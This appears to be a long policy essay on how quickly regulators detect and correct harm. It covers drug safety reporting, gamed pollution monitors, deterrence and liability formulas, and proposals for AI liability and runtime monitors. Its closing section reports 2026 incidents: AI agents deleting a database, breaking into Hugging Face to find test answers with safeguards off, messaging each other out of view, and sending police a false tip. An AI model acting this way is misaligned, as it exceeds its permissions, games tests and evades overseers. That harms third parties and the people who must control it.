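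Daily publication probably has only a small effect on the overall lag. Reports used to wait an average of about six weeks for the quarter to end, which is less than 3 percent of 4.2 years, and the FDA's own staff didn't have to wait for publication. The new system also leaves the requirements for submitting reports unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Daily publication would not have helped detect Vioxx's harm before late 2003 if the FDA's database had been as empty as the World Health Organization's.

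Evaluating a signal still takes time. The FDA listed 13 potential signals for July to September 2025. By 18 December it had updated labels for two of them and was still considering whether to act on the other 11, though it had issued public notices about two of those. The agency keeps each quarter's list online until it has resolved every signal on it, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* still includes lists from 2015.

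The new system includes AI tools that redact private information and digitize reports. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a generative AI assistant that can summarize adverse events. These tools could reduce the time staff spend on paperwork, but they can't detect reactions that nobody reported. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the pace of further changes is uncertain after high-level departures at the agency.

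## Continuous monitoring compared with periodic reports

The FDA's daily publication of adverse event reports may save little time, and so may more frequent checks of any kind, because the detection lag also depends on how likely each check is to find the problem.

### The arithmetic of inspection

Suppose an inspector checks a factory every τ months, and each check has a probability p of catching an ongoing violation. If the violation starts at a random time, the next check comes τ/2 months later on average. Catching it takes 1/p checks on average, so 1/p − 1 of them miss it, and each miss adds τ months. The expected delay is therefore:

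τ/2 + τ(1/p − 1) = τ(1/p − 1/2)

| Chance that one check catches the violation | Annual checks | Quarterly checks | Daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3 months | 1.8 months | 15 hours |
| 50% | 18 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 days |
| 5% | 19.5 years | 4.9 years | 20 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 250 years | 2.7 years |
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

Daily checks do well in the table even when each one is poor, because the calculation treats every check as an independent chance to find the violation. In practice, an inspector who overlooked a hidden pipe yesterday will probably overlook it today. Frequent checks also tend to be more superficial. Thorough annual checks, each with a 60 percent chance of finding a violation, take 14 months on average to find it, while monthly checks with a 5 percent chance take 19.5 months.

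The factory's managers may also know the dates of the checks. If they start the violation just after a check, the way many accounting frauds start just after the annual audit, the expected delay rises to τ/p. If they can pause the violation on the day of each check, p is zero.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

Many American air monitoring sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. The agency estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run on this schedule and $41,000 to run every day.

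*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that sampled the air every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent where a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared where the air had recently been good. There was no gap after a site closed, or around sites that ran every day. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the only plausible explanation.

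Local governments, as well as factories, may have acted to reduce pollution on monitored days. On those days, cities were 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. Local governments have a reason to do this, because a county that fails the standard faces stricter rules and can lose federal highway money.

The EPA's inspector general later ran a similar test with data from 2014 to 2020. EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when one-in-three-day sites were off. The result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive, so the test doesn't confirm Zou's main figure. Pollution was also about 4 percent higher when sites that should run daily were off. A published schedule can't explain that difference, but local agencies could be switching monitors off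 on days when they expect bad air. The inspector general found no proof of deliberate cheating at any particular site.

These gaps can change which areas have to clean up their air. Among the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18 percent would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the EPA had counted the difference. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the monitoring schedule and to screen sites against other pollution data. Hiding the schedule costs far less than running every monitor daily, but the local agencies that operate the monitors still have to know it.

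### Better auditors and more inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year. Before the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings.

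The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and changed the auditors' incentives at a random half of them. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

At the other plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by 80 percent. The same auditors reported more honestly under it, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. In the formula, the experiment raised p and did not change τ. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most,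 because the plants received them all together.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in India, which mainly changed the frequency of inspections. It doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suggest that the random visits were poorly targeted, since inspectors normally use their own judgement about which plants to visit.

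### Automated monitors in China

Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution data and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials were promoted partly based on the results, and they could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number.

From 2012 the government connected the monitors to a network that sent readings straight to the central authorities and the public. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, examined 654 stations in 123 cities that automated on different dates. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average level after automation. Satellite data showed no jump, and the cities kept the same PM10 equipment, so the air had been as dirty before automation and the earlier reports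 had understated the pollution. Of the 74 cities with separate estimates, 33 showed statistically significant underreporting.

Automation changed how often data arrived, but it probably mattered more that it changed who could alter them. A city that could delete readings from its most polluted hours would have produced misleading figures however often it reported. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after automation, perhaps because they had not known how bad the air was.

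### Data with and without penalties in Surat

Two trials in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, help separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of the penalties attached to it. The first installed devices that continuously measured particles in factory chimneys. It covered 373 plants, and a lottery decided when each had to join, according to EPIC India's *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) Emissions Trading Scheme*.

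*Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) compared plants that sent their readings to the regulator with plants that did not yet have to. Each week the regulator texted the five worst plants. A plant that stayed among the worst for four weeks in a row could get a visit from an inspector, who took a separate sample. The regulator could not punish a plant based on the continuous readings alone.

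The trial found no significant effect on pollution. Plants that sent data emitted an average of 20 milligrams per cubic metre less than the comparison plants, against an overall average of 185. The standard error was 29, so a moderate reduction is possible. About 40 percent of the comparison plants had also installed the devices, which might have changed their behaviour even though nobody received their data.

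In the second trial, all 318 plants had to install the devices, and a lottery assigned 162 plants to a market for pollution permits. The regulator capped the group's total emissions and fined any plant that emitted more than its permits allowed. The other 156 plants stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particles and relied on occasional visits. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the market cut emissions by 20 to 30 percent. Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 percent of the time, whereas only 66 percent of plants had met the old standard before the trial. The regulator had fined a couple of plants in the first period, so the others knew it would fine them too if they exceeded their permits.

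Since both groups in the second trial had monitors, continuous measurement alone can't explain the difference. The trial didn't isolate the effect of the fines either, because the cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules and trading reduced the cost of complying. The monitors were still essential, because a regulator can't charge plants for their total emissions without measuring them. Together, the trials suggest that continuous data have little effect until someone has the power to act on them.

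### Inspectors who stay on site

Nuclear regulators shorten the interval between checks by keeping inspectors at the plant. American regulators began piloting this system in June 1974, adopted it in 1977 and had inspectors at every operating plant by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The rollout took seven years, even though it needed no new technology and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident made it more urgent.

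Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch staff at work every day. Inspectors who spend years at one plant may start to see things as its managers do. An early NRC paper recommended having more than one inspector at each site as the best protection against this.

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to reduce inspections while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the cut in routine inspection hours at 38 percent, including changes from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections. Some inspections will be remote. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that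 since 2025 staff have also told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items that each procedure allows.

The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that many inspections found very little. Those are reasonable grounds for dropping some checks, but an inspection can find nothing because the plant prepared for it. Resident inspectors still check plants frequently, though smaller samples could make each check less likely to find a problem.

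The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also keeps teams of examiners at the largest American banks throughout the year. At Wells Fargo, its examiners had the access they needed but apparently did not follow up on the whistleblower complaints about sales practices.

### The consolidated audit trail

After the Flash Crash of May 2010, American regulators had to reconstruct the crash from the separate records of many exchanges and brokers. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks every order for a listed share or option from entry to execution or cancellation.

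The SEC approved the detailed plan in November 2016. The exchanges replaced their main contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting stock orders in June 2020. The last major deadline, for reporting customer information, came in May 2024, 14 years after the crash.

Brokers generally report each day's orders by the following morning. The database can therefore help investigators find manipulation such as Navinder Sarao's much sooner, but unlike an automatic trading pause, it can't stop a crash that lasts minutes.

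Critics also objected that a central record of people's trades would attract hackers and let the government watch investors it had no reason to suspect. In February 2025 the SEC allowed brokers to stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. This reduces the damage a leak could do, but investigators who find a suspicious order now have to ask the broker which customer placed it.

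### Half-yearly company reports

Company accounts may become less frequent, even though trading data have become more frequent. American public companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. In September 2025 President Trump called for reports every six months instead, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the agency would propose letting companies choose between the two schedules. The change requires notice-and-comment rulemaking.

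Supporters of half-yearly reporting argue that quarterly reports encourage managers to put short-term results first. A manager who is about to miss a quarterly profit forecast can cut research or postpone maintenance, which improves that quarter's figures but harms the company later. Companies would also save the cost of two reports a year. But many might keep reporting quarterly because their investors want it, as many British companies did after the UK dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014.

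The formula gives a rough estimate of how less frequent reporting could affect the time it takes to expose accounting fraud. If each quarterly report has a 13.3 percent chance of exposing a fraud, the expected delay is 21 months. If reports are half-yearly and no more revealing, the delay doubles to 42 months. But if one half-yearly report is as likely to expose the fraud as two quarterly ones, its chance is about 25 percent and the delay stays at about 21 months. The true delay probably lies between these figures, since a longer report may contain more information but outsiders would have fewer chances to notice a change. The annual audit would remain in either case.

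### False readings and too many alarms

Regulators needed road tests to expose Volkswagen's cheating software, and more frequent laboratory tests would not have done so. Continuous monitoring can also leave gaps in the data. The Indian research institute CEEW found that most of the factory monitors it studied in India had lost more than 1,000 hours of data in 2019 and 2020. Outages of more than three days made up under 7 percent of the gaps but over 92 percent of the missing hours. A regulator that ignores missing data gives a plant a reason to switch off its monitor when pollution is high.

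Even complete and honest data can be too much for staff to read. The EPA receives more air quality data each year than its staff can properly sample, according to EPA OIG. Automatic alarms help, but when violations are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a system checks a million transactions a day, of which ten are illegal. If it flags 90 percent of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, staff receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. A team that can examine 100 a day will fall further behind every day. Even a correct message is useless if nobody treats it as an alarm, as happened with the 97 emails at Knight Capital.

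### Supervision of and by AI

Periodic supervision becomes harder when a company uses AI agents, which choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that UK financial regulation assumes that people at a firm can foresee and control the risks of its work. An agent may act in ways its user did not expect. The developer knows some of its weaknesses, the company that adapts it knows others, and the bank using it may know neither. An AI system's explanation of its own decision may be plausible but wrong, so a supervisor who reads it months later may learn little.

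The Mills Review, published in 2026 by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, considers the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. It warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decision, or that the responsible people may lack meaningful control. Faster reporting would not solve that problem. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover more of the companies that develop and adapt the AI, and they want regulators to act before harm occurs instead of reviewing it afterwards.

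Supervisors could also use AI to check other AI systems as they work. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose software that would inspect each action before it takes effect and then allow it, change it, block it or send it to a person. The software would also keep a record that is hard to alter. They aim for a decision within a tenth of a second, because a person can't read an alert and respond in time to an attack that spreads in 27 seconds. Nobody has tested the design in use.

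Such a system would cut the interval between checks almost to nothing, but it could still miss the same kind of violation every time. It would also need permission to act without waiting for a person. With the error rates in the earlier example, automatic blocking would stop about 1,000 legitimate transactions a day. Sending every flagged transaction to staff instead would avoid those mistakes but bring back the queue.

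## Theory of delay, deterrence and irreversible harm

Slow correction lets harm build up, and it weakens deterrence because the penalty is so far away. Simple formulas can roughly estimate both effects, but they are less useful for harm that nobody can repair, such as a death or an extinction.

### How harm builds up

Suppose an organization does harm at a constant rate h throughout a correction lag L. The total harm is:

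H = hL

A product that injures 100 people a year for ten years injures 1,000. If sales are growing, the harm usually grows with them. With h as the starting rate and g as the rate of continuous growth, the total is:

H = h(e^(gL) − 1)/g

At 20 percent growth a year, the same product injures about 3,200 people in ten years. More than half of those injuries come in the last three years, so shortening the lag from ten years to seven would prevent most of them.

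Now suppose the organization does everything k times faster. Its harm starts at kh and grows at kg. The k's outside the exponent cancel, which leaves:

H = h(e^(gkL) − 1)/g

In both the growing total and the constant-rate total, khL, speed and lag appear only as the product kL. If an organization works k times as fast, the lag must therefore shrink to L/k to keep the harm the same. If the organization doubles its speed and the lag stays at ten years, the constant-rate total doubles to 2,000 injuries, while the growing total rises from 3,200 to about 26,800. Cutting the lag to five years returns both totals to their original levels.

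These formulas assume that growth never slows, which can't stay true for long, and that the lag doesn't depend on the organization's speed. In practice people would notice a faster harm sooner. Suppose part of the lag, a, is fixed by biology and the rest, b, shrinks in proportion to speed. The constant-rate total is then:

H = kh(a + b/k) = h(ka + b)

For the invented floor sealant, a is the five-year latency period and b is the other 17 years. The total is 22h at normal speed and 67h at ten times the speed, about three times as much, even though every scientist, court and regulator also works ten times faster.

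The margin fits into the same symbols. If harm becomes irreversible or intolerable at a total of H*, a constant-rate organization working at speed k gets there after H*/(kh) years, so the margin is:

M = H*/(kh) − L

Suppose the limit (H*) is 1,500 injuries, the organization causes 100 injuries a year (h), and correction takes ten years. The organization reaches the limit in 15 years, which leaves a margin of five years. The margin falls to zero if injuries occur 1.5 times as fast, and to minus five years if they occur three times as fast. If injuries start at 100 a year and grow continuously at 20 percent a year (g), the organization reaches the limit after ln(1 + gH*/h)/g = 6.9 years, so the margin is minus 3.1 years. In practice, H* is hard to estimate, and people often learn what it is only after passing it.

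### What a distant penalty is worth

A company deciding whether to do something harmful compares the profit with the penalty it expects. If the penalty is F, the chance of having to pay it is p, the company's discount rate is r and payment comes after L years, the expected penalty is worth this much today:

pFe^(−rL)

Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one in three corporate frauds is detected. If a firm has the same chance of paying a $300 million penalty, the expected cost of an immediate penalty is $100 million.

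| Delay | Company, 5% discount rate | Company, 10% discount rate | Manager who may leave, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $90 million | $82 million | $61 million |
| 10 years | $61 million | $37 million | $8.2 million |
| 30 years | $22 million | $5 million | $55,000 |

The last column shows the expected penalty for a manager who cares about the company's penalty as much as its owners do, but only while still working there. If managers leave at a rate m, the chance that one is still there after L years is e^(−mL), and the expected penalty becomes pFe^(−(r+m)L). The table uses an m of 20 percent a year, which means an average stay of five years. At that rate, only one manager in 400 would still be there after 30 years.

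To deter a scheme that earns G today, the penalty has to exceed Ge^(rL)/p, where r is the company's annual discount rate, L is the number of years until the penalty, and p is the probability that the company is penalized. For a profit of $100 million, a 10 percent discount rate and a one-in-three chance of a penalty, that is $366 million after two years and $6 billion after 30. A company worth only $2 billion could not pay the larger amount, so no fine imposed after 30 years would deter it.

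Courts can cancel the discount by adding interest from the date of the harm, which restores the company's incentive but not the manager's. The manager's column also understates deterrence where managers keep their shares after leaving or can face charges personally. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) suggests that legislatures consider making an AI developer's officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators to look for such risks.

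Waiting for a judgment can also make a company more reckless, a problem Ramakrishnan calls a gamble for resurrection. Suppose a company worth $1 billion expects a court to order it to pay $3 billion. Its owners will lose everything if they do nothing. They could invest in a project with a 10 percent chance of earning $5 billion and a 90 percent chance of losing the whole company. The project loses $400 million on average, so it would be a terrible investment for anyone else. But it is worth $300 million to these owners, because it gives them a 10 percent chance of paying the judgment and keeping $3 billion.

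### Liability compared with regulation

Regulators can require care before anyone is hurt, which avoids the problem of distant penalties. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether this is better than relying on lawsuits.

| Condition | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more | The regulator knows more |
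| Ability to pay | Assets cover the harm | Harm exceeds assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can easily identify the cause | Harm is dispersed, delayed or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so few cases arise | Checking compliance is cheap |

Liability suits the case of a tree that falls on a neighbour's garage in almost every respect. The owner knows the tree, can probably pay for the damage and is easy to find. It suits asbestos much less well, because those responsible may not have understood the risk, may be unable to pay and may be hard to identify.

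Shavell also gives a numerical example in which the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the company. The figures fit an accident probability of e^(−0.1x), where x is the dollars spent on care. A company that could do $100,000 of harm should spend $92. If it has assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, it acts as if the harm were $30,000 and spends $80. Spending $12 less more than triples the chance of an accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000.

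A regulator who can't tell the companies apart does best by requiring each of them to spend $86. This requirement works better than liability when companies have $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued, but worse when they have $80,000 and a 90 percent chance. In the second case, the best policy uses both, with a low standard of $70 that affects only the least dangerous companies, while the threat of lawsuits makes the others spend more.

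If the example includes a 12-year wait for the judgment, at 5 percent interest, deterrence falls as much as if the chance of being sued had dropped from 90 percent to 49 percent. Regulation then becomes better than liability even when the injurer has $80,000 in assets. This comparison assumes that the regulator's standard already exists, but OSHA has taken nearly eight years on average to write one.

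Shavell's model also takes each company's knowledge as given, but liability can reduce that knowledge. A company that studies its own risks creates documents that plaintiffs can use against it, so it may choose not to study them. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI, where the developers have most of the expertise and society depends on them to discover the dangers. Their superior knowledge favours liability under the first condition, but that advantage shrinks if liability discourages them from learning more.

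### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages can replace a wrecked car, but damages for a death go to someone other than the victim. Money can't restore the IQ points that children lose from lead exposure. It can't buy a replacement for an extinct species either, and the people who would have valued that species may not be born yet. Human extinction would leave no one to pay or receive damages.

Economists put a price on the risk of death. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, they receive $10 million in total, and on average one of them will be killed. That figure is a reasonable basis for deciding how much to spend on guardrails, but it doesn't imply that any of the workers would agree to die for $10 million. Damages for a death can support the victim's family, but they help the victim only if the prospect of paying them leads the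 company to reduce the risk beforehand.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that making an irreversible choice now gives up the chance to use information that arrives later, a loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The value of keeping that chance is called quasi-option value.

Suppose a new pesticide would earn $60 million in each of two periods but would wipe out a wild bee species. The bee's pollination is worth $20 million in the first period. In the second, there is a 40 percent chance that it will be worth $200 million and a 60 percent chance that it will be worth $10 million. Scientists will know which before the second period starts. All figures are present values.

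- **Approve now:** 60 + 60 = $120 million.
- **Ban for good:** 20 + (0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10) = $106 million.
- **Wait, then choose:** 20 + (0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60) = $136 million.

An analyst who compared only the two immediate choices would approve the pesticide. Waiting is better because the regulator can keep the bee if it turns out to be valuable and approve the pesticide if it doesn't. The quasi-option value is $16 million, the gain from waiting over the better immediate choice.

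This gain depends on the regulator learning something between the first period and the second. If nobody studies the bee, waiting is worth only $106 million. A year's delay would therefore achieve little with a chemical whose first cancers appear after 25 years, unless a quicker test exists.

It is unclear how large the effect is in real decisions. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the effect mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued learning more before committing at over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

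### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for information about a technology becomes expensive if people come to depend on it in the meantime. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change a technology but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive. If replacing a technology costs $1 million at first and the cost doubles every two years, it exceeds $1 billion after 20 years.

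Leaded gasoline is a poor example of the first half of the dilemma, that harm is hard to foresee early on, because experts warned about it before sales began. OxyContin is a good example of the second half, that a product is hard to control once it is widely used, because Purdue made the tablet harder to crush only after many people had become addicted. CFCs are an exception to the second half because DuPont expected to profit from the replacements.

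Collingridge advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse. For a new product, that could mean selling it in one region first and keeping the old product in production. Rules need to be easy to change too. Lawfare gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for AI models above a certain size, which would miss dangerous models once developers learned to build them smaller.

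### When precaution does harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions have risks of their own. Keeping a medicine off the market protects people from its side effects, but it also does irreversible harm when patients it would have cured die without it.

The correction lag helps to decide whether a regulator should approve a product now or wait for more evidence. Suppose a new drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10 percent chance of killing 3,000 more people a year than it saves, and one more year of trials would settle which. Waiting gives up 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 lives on average. Approving the drug now loses 0.1 × 3,000 × L = 300L lives on average, where L is the number of years regulators would take to recognize the harm and withdraw the drug. Immediate approval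 is therefore better only if the lag is shorter than three years. Harmful drugs can stay on sale longer than that, as Vioxx did for over five years. A regulator that can withdraw products quickly has less reason to delay approving them.

Delay can also improve a decision to regulate. If a rule makes companies scrap equipment they can't resell, the regulator may gain by waiting for better evidence, just as it can by waiting to approve a pesticide. The OECD points out that people use this argument to postpone action on climate change, where it applies in both directions, because the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and some of the warming can't be reversed. Whether to wait depends on which loss is larger and harder to reverse. Few regulations do as much harm as a mass poisoning, but a ban on a useful medicine might.

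### Remedies before the harm

A court can order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it injures anyone. But according to a National Academies volume, courts traditionally granted such injunctions only when terrible and irreparable damage was about to happen, because many apparent threats turn out not to be real. That test works for a dam about to burst, but it is hard to meet for a disease with a long latency period, as is the test for OSHA's emergency standards.

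Under licensing, a regulator doesn't have to prove imminent harm, because the company must show that its product is safe enough to sell. Frances Kelsey used this requirement to keep thalidomide off the American market. But licensing also delays useful products, and a regulator may not know enough to judge them. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers should have a legal duty to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan had called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed rules might be premature, but came to favour such rules as dangerous capabilities emerged. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues against treating lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrives.

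A regulator can require a company to post a bond, a sum the company deposits before it starts operating and gets back if no harm appears by a set date. Because the money is already set aside, the company can't avoid paying it by going bankrupt. American coal mining companies have to post bonds to pay for restoring the land. Bonds work less well for harms that are enormous or slow to appear. No company could deposit enough to cover a global catastrophe, and long-term deposits are expensive. If a company's capital costs 10 percent a year and the deposit earns 3 percent, a $1 billion bond costs it $70 million a year, and for asbestos the money would have to stay locked up for 40 years.

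In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging AI companies for catastrophes that have not happened. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been part of something much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In a simplified version, the extra damages would be:

(chance of catastrophe × harm it would do) / chance of a smaller accident

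Suppose releasing a system creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. If the chance of a smaller accident is 1 in 10, damages of $1 billion would make the company expect to pay $100 million. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which few companies could pay. Weil concedes that the proposal would not work very well if companies expected few smaller accidents. It could also encourage companies to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore base the damages heavily on whether the precautions that prevent smaller accidents also prevent catastrophes.

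Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would also have to guess how a small accident relates to a catastrophe, and companies might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than preventing accidents. Weil replies, in a piece published by the Institute for Law & AI, that every policy for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk. This is true, but a regulator can revise its estimate for a whole industry, while different juries could reach very different figures for the same accident.

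Trout would instead charge developers a fee before each large training run. The government would set the fee using a survey of experts, including the developers, and reward answers that proved more common than other respondents had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for respondents who expect most others to be honest. Developers would pay in advance, so neither bankruptcy nor delay would weaken the fee. But if most experts honestly underestimate a danger, the fee will be too low, and Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

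Weil's damages also depend on companies knowing about them in time. Courts can't announce a rule before they have a case, and if AI capabilities advanced suddenly, the first cases would finish too late to influence anyone. Weil therefore suggests that legislatures set the rule in advance and require developers to buy liability insurance, which would give a cautious insurer a say before training or release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the harms AI has caused so far, but not catastrophes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes capping developers' liability, as the law does for nuclear power, so that insurers can afford to cover it.

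Weil and the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted a model bill, also want strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan replies that this can weaken incentives when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything whether it caused $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prefer a 1 percent risk of the smaller harm to a 1 percent risk of the larger one. Under a negligence rule, extra care at least improves its chance of owing nothing.

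More money would be available for damages if rival companies had to help pay them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which other AI companies would pay whatever the responsible one could not, with the riskiest paying the most. This would give them a reason to watch one another. Weil estimates that a related idea, holding everyone involved jointly liable, would increase the largest harm that could be paid for by less than a factor of ten.

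## AI agents and AI-run organizations so far

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on other organizations' computer systems without permission. These incidents provide the first actual lags to compare with those for drugs, frauds and factories. Where the dates are known, the activity ended within six weeks, but the public learned of it up to three and a half months after it began. The first state lawsuit was filed after four months, and no court has ruled on it yet.

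### Five incidents

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Public disclosure | Legal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | Late April, in about nine seconds | The company, presumably at once | Press reports | None known |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator, 2 June; outside researchers, late August | Early September | OpenAI filed a report with the EU |
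| OpenAI agents misuse the coding platform RubyGems | May | Outside researchers, later | By September | OpenAI filed no report with the EU |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Letter from several states, 4 August; California lawsuit, 16 November |
| Anthropic's Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, by 7 October | 9 October | None known |

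Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was the fastest to stop an intrusion. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents searched other companies' systems for the test answers. According to Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, about two and a half days later. By then the agents had run code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

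Tracing the agents to OpenAI took another week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing who had launched them, but agents went on attacking OpenAI's own research network until 19 July.

California disputes part of OpenAI's account. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If OpenAI did learn of it that way, its monitoring missed the attack entirely rather than detecting it late, as in OpenAI's account.

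In either version, OpenAI missed an earlier warning. In late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face cut the agents off, one of OpenAI's teams saw them exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules. The managers who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. As at Wells Fargo, people inside the organization had the information long before anyone acted on it.

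Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 44 days after the break-in ended. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

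The investigation was unusually quick for an inquiry into corporate harm, but OpenAI set the terms. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the events in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators' access and kept the final say over publication.

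The legal response to the Hugging Face break-in also started early. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported that California sued on 16 November. That was 130 days after the agents' first recorded action.

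The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and asks for an injunction and penalties. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all the incidents. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power.

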